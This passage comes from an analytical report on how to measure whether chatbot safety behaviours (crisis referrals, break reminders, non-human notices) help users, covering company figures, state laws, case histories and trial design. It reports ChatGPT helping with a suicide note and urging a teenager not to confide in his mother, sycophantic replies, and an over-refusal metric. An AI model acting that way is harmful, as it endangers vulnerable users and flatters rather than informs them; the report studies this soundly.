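| Non-human reminder | Regular users of companion chatbots | A reminder every three hours, or none | Loneliness and time with other people |
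| Break reminder | People in very long sessions | A pop-up, or none | Sleep and mood the next day |
| Ending the conversation | People whose chat has set off a safety rule | A closed chat, or an open one with the same warning | Distress and where they turn next |

The comparison for crisis referrals matters most, because a mistake in either direction could lead to deaths. The realistic comparison is between a standard referral and a potentially better one, with no group that goes without, since withholding a hotline number from suicidal people would be hard to justify and would break the law in some states. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest giving crisis resources while also acknowledging what the person has written, explaining the concern clearly and helping them find a feasible next step. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a survey, and nobody has tested whether people who get such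 a message do better.

Companies may have run some of these comparisons without publishing them. When OpenAI introduced its break reminders in August 2025, it promised to keep adjusting when and how they appear. *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (9to5Mac, 2025) reports that the company measures success by whether people come back rather than how long they stay. Return visits are a better measure than time spent chatting, but a user who stopped coming back because they had made friends would still count as a failure.

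## Evidence from deployed systems, laws and individual cases

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. No trial could enrol that many, so companies are best placed to learn whether protective behaviours help, but their published figures don't measure this.

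### What companies publish

The table sorts the main figures from OpenAI and Anthropic by what they measure. None of them measures how users fared.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Detection |
| OpenAI | 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Detection |
| OpenAI | 65% fewer faulty replies about suicide, 80% fewer about emotional reliance | Compliance with policy |
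| OpenAI | 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Compliance with policy |
| Anthropic | 98.6% to 99.3% appropriate replies to single messages that show clear risk | Compliance with policy |
| Anthropic | 86% (Opus 4.5) and 78% (Sonnet 4.5) appropriate behaviour in longer conversations | Compliance with policy |
| Anthropic | At most 0.075% of harmless requests refused | Compliance with policy |

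OpenAI says its detection method has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations, so the true rates could differ a good deal from the published ones.

The 65% and 80% reductions are relative, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A 65% cut could take the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does give starting and final rates for its automated tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. Failures fell from 23% to 9% in the test about suicide, a cut of 61%, and from 73% to 8% in the test about other mental health problems, a cut of 89%. For those other problems, the estimated cut in live traffic was only 65%.

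When a user seems too reliant on ChatGPT, OpenAI wants the model to encourage contact with other people. The new model did what OpenAI wanted in 97% of test conversations, compared with 50% for the old one. These percentages don't measure whether users contacted anyone as a result.

Anthropic's refusal figure is unusual because it measures overprotection. It is good evidence that these models rarely refuse harmless questions, such as those about suicide prevention research. It does not cover the crisis banner, which a separate classifier triggers. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude gets on Claude.ai, so users there may see somewhat different replies.

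Another of Anthropic's tests shows how a company can have to choose between protecting users and pleasing them. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. That may have been the right decision, since constant contradiction could drive people away, but without data on how users fared, Anthropic could not know whether the more agreeable model was better for them.

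Similarly, OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, which are notes that help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time. This suggests that the summaries do not make ordinary conversations worse, but it does not show how they affect someone in danger.

Anthropic tells users on its help page about crisis lines that studies consistently show that crisis counselling reduces distress. This is a reason to put people in touch with a counsellor, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people call because of the banner.

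There is even less information about other safeguards. OpenAI has introduced break reminders and announced a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. In August 2025 it was considering letting teenagers name an emergency contact. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. OpenAI cited its break reminders and parental controls when eight states sued it that October, but it does not appear to have published evidence of how they affect sleep, distress or self-harm.

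### What the laws require

New York's first law on AI companions and California's SB 243 were among the earliest to require protective behaviours. California has since passed a stricter law for minors, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide.

| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 | California's Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
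| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone who might be misled, and every three hours for known minors | For minors, repeated periodically |
| Breaks | No rule | A reminder every three hours for known minors | Default limits for minors of one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Suicidal users | Detection and referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | For minors, referral, with extra steps if the danger is imminent |
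| Reporting | None | Number of referrals and details of protocols, from July 2027 | Independent audits, the first by January 2029 |
| Measurement of effects on users | Not required | Not required | Tests of whether safeguards work, but no set outcome |

In New York, a company that leaves out the reminder can be fined up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The fines go to a suicide prevention fund. None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) covers reporting, so the state will not routinely learn how many people get a reminder or a referral, or how they fare afterwards.

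The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. In the worked example at the start, a company would report 26,200 referrals, but this number would not show that 19,800 of them went to people who were not at risk. The total counts notifications rather than people, so a chatbot that gives the same user a hotline number ten times could add ten to it. The total could rise because more users are in crisis, because the detector is more sensitive or because the chatbot repeats itself more. The law also bars companies from including anything else in the report, so a company that had measured how users fared would have to publish the results elsewhere.

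SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This rule could produce useful data if companies gave users a validated questionnaire before and some time after a referral. But a company can probably comply by using such methods only to decide who is at risk. Anthropic describes its evidence-based methods as ways of judging how specific and imminent a risk is.

Adam's Law comes closest to requiring a check on whether safeguards work. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires auditors to document the testing "performed to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations". The law does not define efficacy, so tests with simulated users might be enough. Companies must publish a summary, but the full audit reports are confidential once they reach the attorney general. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The risk assessments must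 cover harms caused by a child's use of a chatbot, but it is doubtful whether these include harm from being cut off after an hour.

When a child is in imminent danger, California's chatbot law also requires companies either to notify a parent whose account is linked or to give the child a quick way to connect with a crisis line. Lecher (2026), however, writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies will have to alert parents. The difference matters for teenagers who would stop confiding in a chatbot if it might tell their parents.

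Other states are following, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Oregon and Washington will require companies to publish how many crisis referrals they give, under laws that take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires companies to measure what the referrals achieve.

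New York's second law also begins on 1 January 2027, and it regulates a chatbot's manner as well as its safety messages. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen features for users under 18, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst whom Levy interviewed, thinks it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Cautious companies may therefore make their chatbots colder towards teenagers. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a colder chatbot did British adults no measurable emotional harm on average, but it is not known whether the same is true for lonely teenagers.

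### Comparing states

These laws could produce some of the missing evidence by creating natural experiments, in which an event outside researchers' control changes things for some people but not for other, similar people. A natural experiment can partly replace random assignment if the two groups don't differ in any other way.

States differ in how often a chatbot must remind users that it is not human. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the rules as they stood in June 2026, including those of laws not yet in force:

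| Minimum frequency of reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

Suppose researchers survey teenagers in Washington and Oregon before and after both laws begin in January 2027. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale rises from 40 to 43 in Washington, where reminders come hourly, and from 41 to 43 in Oregon, where they come every three hours. The standard method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

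(43 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 1

Hourly reminders would then appear to have made teenagers one point lonelier than three-hourly reminders did. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the states and the effects of anything that affects both equally, such as a new version of ChatGPT. It gives the right answer only if loneliness would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states. Researchers can check whether loneliness changed by similar amounts in the two states in earlier years, but they cannot prove that this pattern would have continued.

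There are several practical problems with such a comparison.

- Companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere, because one product is cheaper to run than several. Teenagers in Oregon would then get hourly reminders too, and the comparison would show no effect even if the reminders did harm.
- Each law changes several things at once. Washington's, for example, requires measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while Oregon's rule on this applies to minors. A difference in loneliness could come from either provision.
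- Few people are in a chat long enough to see a second reminder. If 5% of teenagers are, and the reminders make them two points lonelier, the state average rises by only 0.1 points. Researchers would need to survey heavy users of companion chatbots to have much chance of detecting this.
- Other events may coincide with a law. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the states suing OpenAI, and publicity about the lawsuits could change how families there use chatbots.

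Researchers could already compare adults in New York and California. Throughout 2026, New York required companion chatbots to remind adults every three hours that they were not talking to a human, while California required no recurring reminders for adults. No study comparing how the two groups fared appears to have been published.

California may also create a natural experiment. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of its own requirements don't start until July. For those six months, California will apparently have no rule requiring break reminders for minors. If some companies switch the reminders off, researchers could study what happens to teenagers who no longer get them, though many companies will probably leave them on because other states require them. In July, the new law's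 time limits will start together with rules that turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, so it will be hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

IAPP describes a federal bill that would set a national standard, including mandatory breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. If Congress passed it, researchers could no longer make most of these comparisons between states, because every state would have the same rule.

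### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

From July 2027, Californians under 18 will by default lose access to a companion chatbot after an hour. People just under and just over 18 should be much alike in other ways, so if sleep or distress changes suddenly at the 18th birthday, the time limit may be the cause. Researchers call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Many people also leave school or move away from home around 18, and they gain access to services such as Claude that do not admit minors. Researchers should therefore compare 18th birthdays before and after July 2027, because the new limits could not explain a jump in distress at 18 that existed before then. The result would apply to people near 18 and might be quite different for 13-year-olds. Some teenagers will also get round the age checks, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

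Privacy rules make the comparison harder. In California, app developers will learn only which of four age brackets a user belongs to, according to Eichen and Leong. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's second law requires companies to delete age data after checking it. These protections are sensible, but companies may not know who is just under or just over 18 as a result. Researchers could recruit users independently and ask for their dates of birth.

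Companies could use a similar design without waiting for a law. A crisis detector typically scores each conversation and triggers a message when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, people who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably in almost the same state, but only those who score 0.81 see the message. A company could contact a sample of both groups a week later to estimate what the message does, without withholding it from anyone who would normally get it. The same method would work for a system that predicts age, by comparing users it only just classifies as minors with those it only just classifies as adults. However, a company would learn little from borderline cases about how the message affects people who score far above the threshold, such as someone who states plainly that they are about to die.

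### Sudden changes to a product

In February 2023 Replika's maker blocked erotic role play with its companions. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Users wrote on Reddit that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers. Many described grief, and the forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. The company restored the old behaviour in March for people who had joined before February.

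The change very probably caused much of the distress, because the distress appeared so soon afterwards and so many users named the change as the reason. The kind of harm, and how common it was, are less clear. The people who posted were among the most attached users, and some had paid for the feature they lost. Reading hundreds of unhappy posts may have made others unhappier. Posts from those weeks also can't show whether anyone was worse off six months later, or whether some users were better off with less intense companions. A better study would have followed a random sample of Replika users and compared those who had used the role play with those who had not.

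The episode is better evidence about the sudden loss of intimacy than about crisis messages. It supports the concern that an abrupt restriction can hurt people who already depend on a chatbot. Introducing the restriction gradually, or applying it only to new users, might have avoided much of the distress.

Character.AI made a larger change in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the change about four weeks in advance and limited minors to two hours a day in the meantime. Some teenagers on Reddit were angry or sad, while others were relieved because they had been struggling to stop. These reactions do not show whether teenagers on the whole slept better, saw more of their friends or moved to a less careful chatbot.

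Comparing 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds on Character.AI before and after the ban could have answered some of these questions, but only if someone had begun collecting data before it. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the ban's effects from those of exams, holidays or the heavy news coverage of chatbots and suicide in the same weeks, which may have led parents to pay closer attention.

A third example is OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. The update changed the chatbot overnight for millions of people in distress. OpenAI measured how much the replies improved, and it could also have asked a sample of users how they were doing in September and again in November. But by November it had also added break reminders, expanded access to hotlines and begun routing sensitive conversations to other models,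 so a change in well-being would have been hard to attribute to the new model alone.

### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which Sophie had set up to act as a therapist, and wrote about them in the New York Times. ChatGPT urged Sophie to get help but also helped with a suicide note. By Reiley's account, Sophie hid her suicidal thoughts from the human therapist she was seeing. She did tell her parents, two months before she died.

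The conversations show that ChatGPT detected the danger and made referrals, but did not alert anyone else. Reiley has asked whether it should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could intervene. Reporting might have saved Sophie. But she might also have said nothing to a chatbot that would report her, and her parents might then have learned of her thoughts later or not at all. The record does not show which would have happened, because it covers only what happened without reporting.

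Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that Adam Raine, 16, died in California in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents are suing OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It denies causing his death and says he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

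The two sides disagree about responsibility, but their main factual claims are compatible. If both are right, the risk was detected and he was referred to help, but the conversations continued. Some of what ChatGPT wrote was clearly harmful, such as the advice against opening up to his mother. The case is therefore strong evidence that referrals do not protect users sufficiently when the rest of the conversation undermines them. It does not show that the referrals themselves did harm, or that he would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversation the first time he mentioned suicide, since he might then have turned to his family, to another chatbot or to nobody.

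Collecting more reports of deaths would not solve this problem. Suppose 10,000 suicidal people receive a referral, and ten of them would have died without it. Perhaps five die if the referral helps, and 15 if it harms. In both situations, every bereaved family can truthfully report that a chatbot gave a hotline number and that the person later died. The people the referral saved do not appear in these reports, and may not know that it saved them.

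Databases of AI incidents are useful for discovering how systems fail, and a single well-documented case can justify fixing an obvious fault at once. But the number of reports, like the number of complaints, depends on who is willing to make one, and it also depends on publicity.

Adam's Law may lead to better records. From July 2027, companies must keep a child's conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in certain cases. The duty applies if the company has notified a parent of an imminent danger, or knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chatbot. Because the records will include children who survived, researchers could compare their conversations with those of children who died, and check whether the chatbot had kept talking, repeated a hotline number or closed the chat. They would have to account for children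 in greater danger triggering more safety messages. They would also need permission to see the conversations, because the law does not give them access.

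## How to design a trial that could detect harm

Natural experiments depend on luck and somebody having collected the right data beforehand. A company that runs a chatbot does not have to wait for one, because its software can already show different replies to different users. The trial most worth running would compare the two most disputed replies to suicidal messages, one that gives a hotline number and closes the topic and one that gives the same number and continues a supportive conversation.

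### The two replies

Both groups get the same opening message, which acknowledges what the user wrote and gives a local hotline number. In the bare referral group, the chatbot then explains that it can't discuss the subject further, repeats the number if the user raises the subject again, and stays available for other topics. In the continued conversation group, it keeps talking with the user about what is wrong. Everything else is identical, including the filters against describing methods and the emergency message for someone who is about to act on a plan.

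The trial needs an exact definition of "continued conversation". When Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots, none of them consistently recommended help, attended to the user's safety, made its own limits clear and asked what was stopping the user from getting help. The trial's chatbot should have written rules for each of these behaviours, such as asking about obstacles after the user first refuses help and suggesting human help again before the conversation ends. Researchers should then read a sample of transcripts to check how often the chatbot followed the rules. Otherwise, a finding of no difference might only mean that the two groups got similar replies.

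The company should also keep the same model throughout the trial. An update partway through could change how the chatbot behaves after a refusal, and the result would then combine the effects of two versions.

### Who enters and when

Software assigns each person to a group when the detector first flags them, though earlier assignment also works. Koko, the peer-support app, assigned users when they opened an account, because its existing tool for testing features such as colour schemes worked that way. According to Jaroszewski and colleagues, the tool gave each user a random string of characters, added up the characters' values and sorted users by whether the total was odd or even. Early assignment did not undermine the comparison, because the two versions of the app were the same until a post triggered the classifier.

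Each participant should stay in the same group for the whole trial. If the software assigned each conversation to a group separately, the same user might get a long talk on Monday and a closed topic on Thursday, and nobody could tell which one affected how the user felt on Friday.

Users should enter the trial at their first flag only, because later flags depend partly on how the assistant replied to earlier ones. A user who learns from a bare referral not to mention suicide will set off fewer flags, and would gradually drop out of the data if researchers counted flagged conversations instead of people.

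Chance can still leave one group with more people in serious danger, especially in a small trial. In the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, Simon and colleagues used software to assign patients in balanced blocks of six or nine, separately for each health system and for each of the two questionnaire answers that made patients eligible. A chatbot trial could balance its groups in the same way by age and detector score.

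### Why the analysis should include everyone flagged

Some people in the trial will be false positives, and some will close the app before reading the reply. Leaving them out of the analysis can create a difference between the groups where none exists.

Suppose the two replies are equally safe, and 300 of the 10,000 people in each group later harm themselves. The researchers then exclude everyone who told the chatbot that it had misread them. In the bare referral group, where the topic closes quickly, this removes 500 people, including five who later harm themselves. In the continued conversation group, it removes 1,500, including 15 who do. Among the people who remain, 295 of 9,500 (3.1%) in the first group and 285 of 8,500 (3.4%) in the second harm themselves. Continued conversation now appears to raise self-harm by 8%, although it has no effect.

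Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did next. It fits the company's decision because the company will send the reply to everyone its detector flags. Simon and colleagues argue that researchers should treat low participation and high dropout as findings about a programme, not flaws in the trial.

### Ranking the possible outcomes

The outcomes below run from the weakest evidence about how people fared to the strongest.

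| Outcome | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Users who leave quietly or die, and the difference between annoyance and injury |
| Satisfaction | Harm that users like or do not notice, and the views of anyone who gives no rating |
| Return to the chat | The reason: a user who stays away may have found a friend, found another chatbot or died |
| Distress scale | Rare disasters, and people too unwell or too angry to fill it in |
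| Contact with care | Whether the care did any good, and help from family and friends |
| Self-harm in medical records | Self-harm that never comes to a doctor's attention |
| Death | All suffering short of death |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a person can feel much better without seeing anyone, or can see a clinician who does not help. Contact with care ranks above distress here mainly because researchers can check it against records, whereas a distress score depends entirely on the user's own account.

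As in the outreach trial, the groups might differ in how readily they go to hospital after hurting themselves. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with only the most serious injuries and also ask about self-harm in questionnaires.

### How many people each outcome needs

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

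where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups in whom it happens. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the replies are equally good (5% two-sided significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The difference is squared at the bottom of the formula, so halving the harm one wants to detect roughly quadruples the trial.

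*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* reported that about 3% of usual-care patients harmed themselves over 18 months. Detecting a rise from 3% to 3.9% would take about 6,450 people per group, since the bracketed term in the formula is 0.0291 + 0.0375 = 0.0666 and the squared difference is 0.000081. The table uses the same formula for other outcomes and a similar one for the distress scale.

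| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Distress scale | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| Contact with care | 40% against 36% | 2,300 |
| Recorded self-harm | 3% against 3.9% | 6,450 |
| Recorded self-harm | 3% against 3.3% | 53,000 |
| Suicide, users in general | 14 against 15.4 per 100,000 a year | 11.8 million |

The last row uses a yearly rate of 14 per 100,000, about the suicide rate of the United States, so it fits a protective behaviour that every user sees, such as a break reminder. Flagged users die by suicide more often, so a trial of them needs fewer people, but still a very large number. In the outreach trial, 45 of 18,644 patients (0.24%) died of self-harm within 18 months. At that rate, detecting a 10% rise in deaths would take about 685,000 people per group.

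False positives further increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose that only a quarter of flagged users are really at risk, and that one reply raises self-harm among them from 3% to 3.9%. The other three quarters have a rate of 0.3% whichever reply they get. Across all flagged users, self-harm then rises from 0.975% to 1.2%, and the trial needs about 33,000 people per group, instead of the 6,450 it would need if every flagged user were at risk. A company with an inaccurate detector will therefore find it harder to learn whether its safety message does harm.

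Measuring outcomes would be harder than finding enough people. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent at more than 1.35 million a week. Even the 23.6 million people in the largest trial would be about 2% of the more than one billion weekly users whom OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) mentions. But OpenAI can't see from its own data who went to hospital or died. Somebody would have to link millions of accounts to death records, which is much harder than showing people different messages.

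The best primary outcome for judging the replies is self-harm in medical records over 18 months, including deaths, because it matters in itself and a trial can be large enough to detect a rise of about a third. Distress after a week and contact with care should be secondary outcomes, since they can reveal smaller effects and are available sooner. Researchers should report deaths separately but not expect a significant difference, and finding none would not show that the replies are equally safe. Complaints and satisfaction are worth recording but should not be used to decide which reply is better.

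The size of the difference a trial should look for is partly a practical decision. Simon and colleagues asked the leaders of the health systems, who thought they were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut suicide attempts by a quarter. The researchers sized the trial to detect that reduction, with 6,500 patients per group and a stricter standard than the one used here. A company whose reply might reach a million people a week should probably worry about harmful effects much smaller than a quarter.

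### Following people outside the chat

A questionnaire inside the chatbot would miss anyone who stopped using it, and the bare referral may well cause more people to stop. It could also miss distress that some users have started to hide from the chatbot. An independent research team should therefore contact every participant by text message or email, using details collected before assignment. After one day, one week, one month and six months, the team could ask about distress, sleep, self-harm, contact with other people and use of other chatbots. Someone must be on duty to respond when an answer shows that a person is in danger.

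Many people will not reply. In the Koko trial, fewer than half did. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 400 answer, and 20% of those who answer in each group feel worse than before. Judging by the replies, the two groups did equally well. But if 20% of the people who didn't answer in one group feel worse, and 30% in the other, the true rates across each whole group are 20% and 26%.

Jaroszewski and colleagues handled missing answers by multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values predicted from what the researchers know about the person. They did this 1,000 times, and the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the predictions can't use anything the app didn't record, such as whether a user was too desperate to answer.

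A more reliable remedy is to choose 100 of the 600 silent users at random and try hard to reach them with telephone calls, letters and payment. If 80 of them reply and 24 of these (30%) feel worse, the estimate for the whole group becomes 26%, close to the truth. Answers from 80 hard-to-reach people chosen at random improve the estimate more than another 400 answers from people who respond readily.

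Medical records avoid this problem for people who have agreed to share them. Morrin proposes that users donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to records of hospital admissions and self-harm, under strict privacy controls. However, Simon and colleagues warn that a suicide attempt may not appear in their records for three months or more.

### Groups chosen in advance

The average effect may hide large differences, and three groups deserve their own results:

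- People at highest risk, who have the most to gain or lose. Researchers can identify them by what they wrote before assignment, such as a statement of a plan or a past attempt.
- Minors, who may react differently to a closed topic and may have less access to other help.
- False positives. The user's own denial is unreliable, so clinicians who do not know which reply the user got should read the messages that came before it and decide.

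In each case, the information must come from before the chatbot's reply. If researchers defined the highest-risk group by what users wrote later, the reply would influence who belonged to it.

Researchers must name the subgroups they will compare before seeing any results. If the reply being tested has no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. Researchers who test enough combinations of age, sex and diagnosis will find a group that the reply seems to harm.

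To detect a difference in a reply's effect between two equal halves of the sample, a trial needs about four times as many people as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size. If the main comparison needs 6,450 people per group, the subgroup comparison needs nearly 26,000. If the trial can't be that large, researchers can recruit extra minors and extra people at high risk, and should describe any differences between subgroups as tentative.

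### When the average effect is zero

Even a large trial that precisely estimates no average difference can miss harm to some users. Researchers could record beforehand whether each user has somebody to call, then measure distress a week later.

| Users | Distressed after bare referral | Distressed after continued conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Half who have somebody to call | 10% | 20% |
| Half who have nobody to call | 30% | 20% |
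| Everyone | 20% | 20% |

The average difference is zero, but among people with nobody to call, the bare referral left ten more in every hundred distressed than continued conversation did. It must therefore have harmed at least 10% of that group, or 5% of everyone. By the same reasoning, continued conversation must have harmed at least 10% of the people who did have somebody to call, perhaps because they stayed in the chat instead of calling.

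The bare referral harmed at least 5% of people, and could have harmed as many as 20% if everyone it left distressed would have been fine with the other reply. The trial can't narrow this range, because each person got only one of the replies. *What's the Harm?* (2022) develops a general method for calculating such limits from everything researchers know about people before assignment, and points out that a change with no average effect isn't necessarily harmless. If researchers hadn't asked people whether they had somebody to call, the lower limit in this example would have been zero and the trial wouldn't have detected the harm.

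If a later trial confirmed the pattern, the company could get better results by giving the two kinds of user different replies than by giving everyone the same one.

### Showing that one reply is no worse

Companies often conclude that a change is safe because a test found no significant difference. Small trials almost never find one, so this practice gives companies an incentive to run small trials.

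In a non-inferiority test, researchers assume that the new reply is unacceptably worse than the current one unless the data show otherwise. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would accept. They accept the new reply only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the safe side of that margin. If 3% of people harm themselves after the current reply and the margin is 0.9 percentage points, researchers would have to rule out more than nine extra people harming themselves per 1,000.

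| Margin | Extra people self-harming per 1,000 that it tolerates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | 9 | 5,600 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 18,300 |
| 0.3 points | 3 | 50,800 |

(These numbers assume that the replies are in fact equally safe, and keep the 80% chance of success.)

A company in a hurry will prefer the top row, but a generous margin can let a significantly worse reply pass. Suppose that a trial with 20,000 people per group finds 0.45 points more self-harm with the new reply, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.80. The whole interval lies below the margin of 0.9, so the new reply passes, but it also lies above zero, so the new reply is significantly worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on online product experiments, recommends testing for both non-inferiority and deterioration to guard against margins that are too wide. A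 reply that fails the deterioration test should not count as safe, even if it passed the non-inferiority test.

The margin is the amount of extra self-harm people would accept in return for the new reply's other advantages. No formula gives the right margin, so clinicians and people who have been suicidal should help to set it.

### When to stop

The trial should stop early if one reply is clearly doing harm. An independent board reviews the results at fixed times, and the company and the research staff do not see them. In the outreach trial, Simon and colleagues planned three such reviews a year, starting 12 months after the first patients entered.

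Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, which could lead a company to drop the better reply. Five checks at the ordinary 5% threshold would stop about 14% of trials in which the replies were equally safe, so boards set a stricter threshold for early checks. With 3,000 people per group followed to the end and 90 cases of self-harm in one group, a 1% threshold would be reached at about 128 cases in the other.

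The outreach trial's rules allowed stopping for harm but not for benefit, because ending a helpful programme early would only have sent everyone back to usual care. In a trial comparing two active replies, the board can stop if either group does much worse than the other, because the company can then give everybody the better reply.

If a chatbot describes a method of suicide or talks a user out of telling their family, the company should suspend that reply at once, without waiting for statistics. With hundreds of suicide attempts expected, Simon and colleagues saw no point in reviewing each one, because a review could not show whether the programme had caused it. But a chatbot trial has transcripts, which sometimes do show a fault.

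A chatbot trial could fill up too quickly for a stopping rule to protect anyone. The outreach trial enrolled about 100 patients a week in its first year or so, but ChatGPT flags so many people that a trial of 12,900 could fill up in under two hours, long before anyone knew how the first participants had fared. The trial should start with perhaps 500 people, wait for their one-week results, and then expand in stages.

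### Whether the comparison is fair to participants

Researchers may randomly assign people to treatments only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. That condition holds here because clinicians and other experts have good reasons to disagree about whether a chatbot should hand the user over quickly or stay in the conversation. Nepal and colleagues call for experiments on which responses to a refused referral lead people to seek help. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, ask for follow-up studies of how chatbot responses affect users.

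The trial should exclude users to whom this uncertainty doesn't apply. Hardly anyone would defend closing the topic on a person who has just taken an overdose, for example. Such people should always get the emergency message and whatever human help the company can arrange, rather than a randomly assigned response. Excluding them is reasonable, even though it means the trial can't show what works for them.

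Comparing two active replies is also much easier to defend than withholding help. Everyone gets the hotline number, and each reply resembles what some chatbots already do, so nobody gets less than they might have got outside the trial. When ethics boards worried about a trial among suicidal patients, Simon and colleagues similarly distinguished the risk people already face from the risk the study adds. They argued that patients in usual care would get exactly the treatment they would have had without the study.

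They also argued that the outreach programmes carried little added risk, because both drew on effective treatments and patients could decline them. One of the programmes appeared to increase self-harm. The boards' decision was defensible given what they knew, but this result shows why trials judged to be minimal risk still need monitoring.

An active comparison of two replies can't show whether either is better than no reply. If both did equal harm, the trial would find no difference between them.

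### Consent and the Koko outcry

Companies already change how chatbots respond to suicidal users, usually for everyone at once and without an ethics review. Giving a new reply to half of users in a monitored trial is arguably safer than giving it to all of them without monitoring. But people who learn that they were in an experiment during a suicidal crisis may feel betrayed. Neville (2025) argues in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* that people who fear a service is misleading them may not reach out at all, which would be especially bad in a study of help-seeking.

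A test that Koko ran in October 2022 made people angry. Koko let the volunteers who answer posts on its app draft their replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft, and the test involved about 4,000 people and produced some 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, but Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile".

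Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test on Twitter in January 2023 and wrote that it stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the ethicist Art Caplan, who said this was the way to start "if you want to set back the use of AI in mental health". Morris answered that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* also reports him saying that a note in the app told users about the AI.

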